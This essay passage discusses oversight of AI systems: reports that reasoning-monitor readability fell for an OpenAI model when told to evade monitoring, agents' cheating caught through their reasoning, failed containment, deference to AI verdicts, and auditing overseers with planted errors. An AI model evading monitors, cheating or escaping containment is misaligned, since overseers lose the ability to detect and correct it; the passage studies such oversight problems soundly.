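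Reading a model's reasoning might reveal some of what tests miss. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work, and other AI systems can monitor it for signs of deception. However, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitoring works compared with its previous models.

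OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so the drop does not mean that Astra is hiding its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But if monitoring gets weaker, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence that a model can be trusted, because people are less likely to catch a model that only appears to behave well.

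Other developers may also build models whose reasoning is harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a design called looped Transformers. They worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the idea further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Anthropic's confidence that it had caught most of its agents' cheating depended on being able to read the agents' reasoning.

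### When to defer to an AI verdict

People who cannot check a verdict still have to decide how much weight to give it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that if an AI system is reliably better than you in some field, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict. The argument is much the same as Raz's case for following an authority.

Lange rejects this view. He worries that a good record will make an AI system look infallible, so that users assume it has already considered everything they know. If they then set aside their own reasons and the system gives them none, they will have little to help them notice a mistake.

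He proposes that users treat the verdict as one reason among others, though usually a strong one. They should normally defer to a system that has proved itself, but hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
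- The user knows something that the system probably did not consider.

On this account, a good record on checkable tasks justifies deferring on uncheckable ones only if both belong to the field in which people validated the system. An engineer could reasonably defer to an overseer about an ordinary concrete dam if the overseer had done well on many similar dams. She should be more careful about a new type of dam, even if the overseer sounds just as sure.

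Lange's other warning signs are harder to notice on uncheckable tasks. A system's repeated errors will go unnoticed if nobody can recognise them. If the available AI systems make the same mistakes, they will rarely disagree about them. The engineer may still know something the overseer does not, such as how the seepage looked that morning.

Whether she should then overrule the system depends on how good her own judgement is. If the verdict is yes or no, overruling the system makes her more accurate only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. She can check how often she is right when the answers are known, but not when nobody can find them out. She can use Lange's conditions to decide when to hesitate, but not to work out whether she would do better on her own.

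### Who can vouch for an AI overseer

Residents who cannot assess an AI overseer might ask someone else to vouch for it. Much of the current evidence comes from the companies that build these systems. Anthropic used Claude to monitor Claude, and OpenAI tested whether its own monitors could read Astra's reasoning. Both companies published findings unfavorable to themselves, which is some reason to take the findings seriously, but outsiders cannot easily learn what else the companies found.

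Publishing methods helps a little. Anthropic has released the software for its automated researchers, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on small, freely available models, but they would need Anthropic's help to repeat the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8.

After recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports from companies had proven insufficient. He called for mandatory reporting of incidents, powers to investigate serious ones, and greater visibility into how companies use AI systems internally. The public would learn more from these measures about overseers that had failed than about mistakes nobody had noticed.

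An evaluator working inside a company could see more, including failed tests and unreleased systems, but the public would learn only what she was free to publish. A law requiring audits could give her access the company would rather refuse, and protect her if she reported bad results. But if the law required the company to publish only whether it had passed, the public would still not know which tasks she had tested.

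A public register could show which auditors are qualified and who pays them. A voluntary agreement between companies and a government would show what the companies promised, but outsiders could not tell whether they kept their promises unless someone independent was allowed to check.

An outside evaluator cannot check answers when nobody knows the right ones, but she could test the assumptions behind trusting the overseer's good record. She could plant known errors in its ordinary work, where tests would be harder for it to distinguish from real use. She could also measure whether it tends to miss the same errors as the system it checks, and publish how its unchecked work differs from the work people have tested it on. The company would have to keep her planted errors out of training. Otherwise, the overseer might do well only because it had learned to catch those particular errors.
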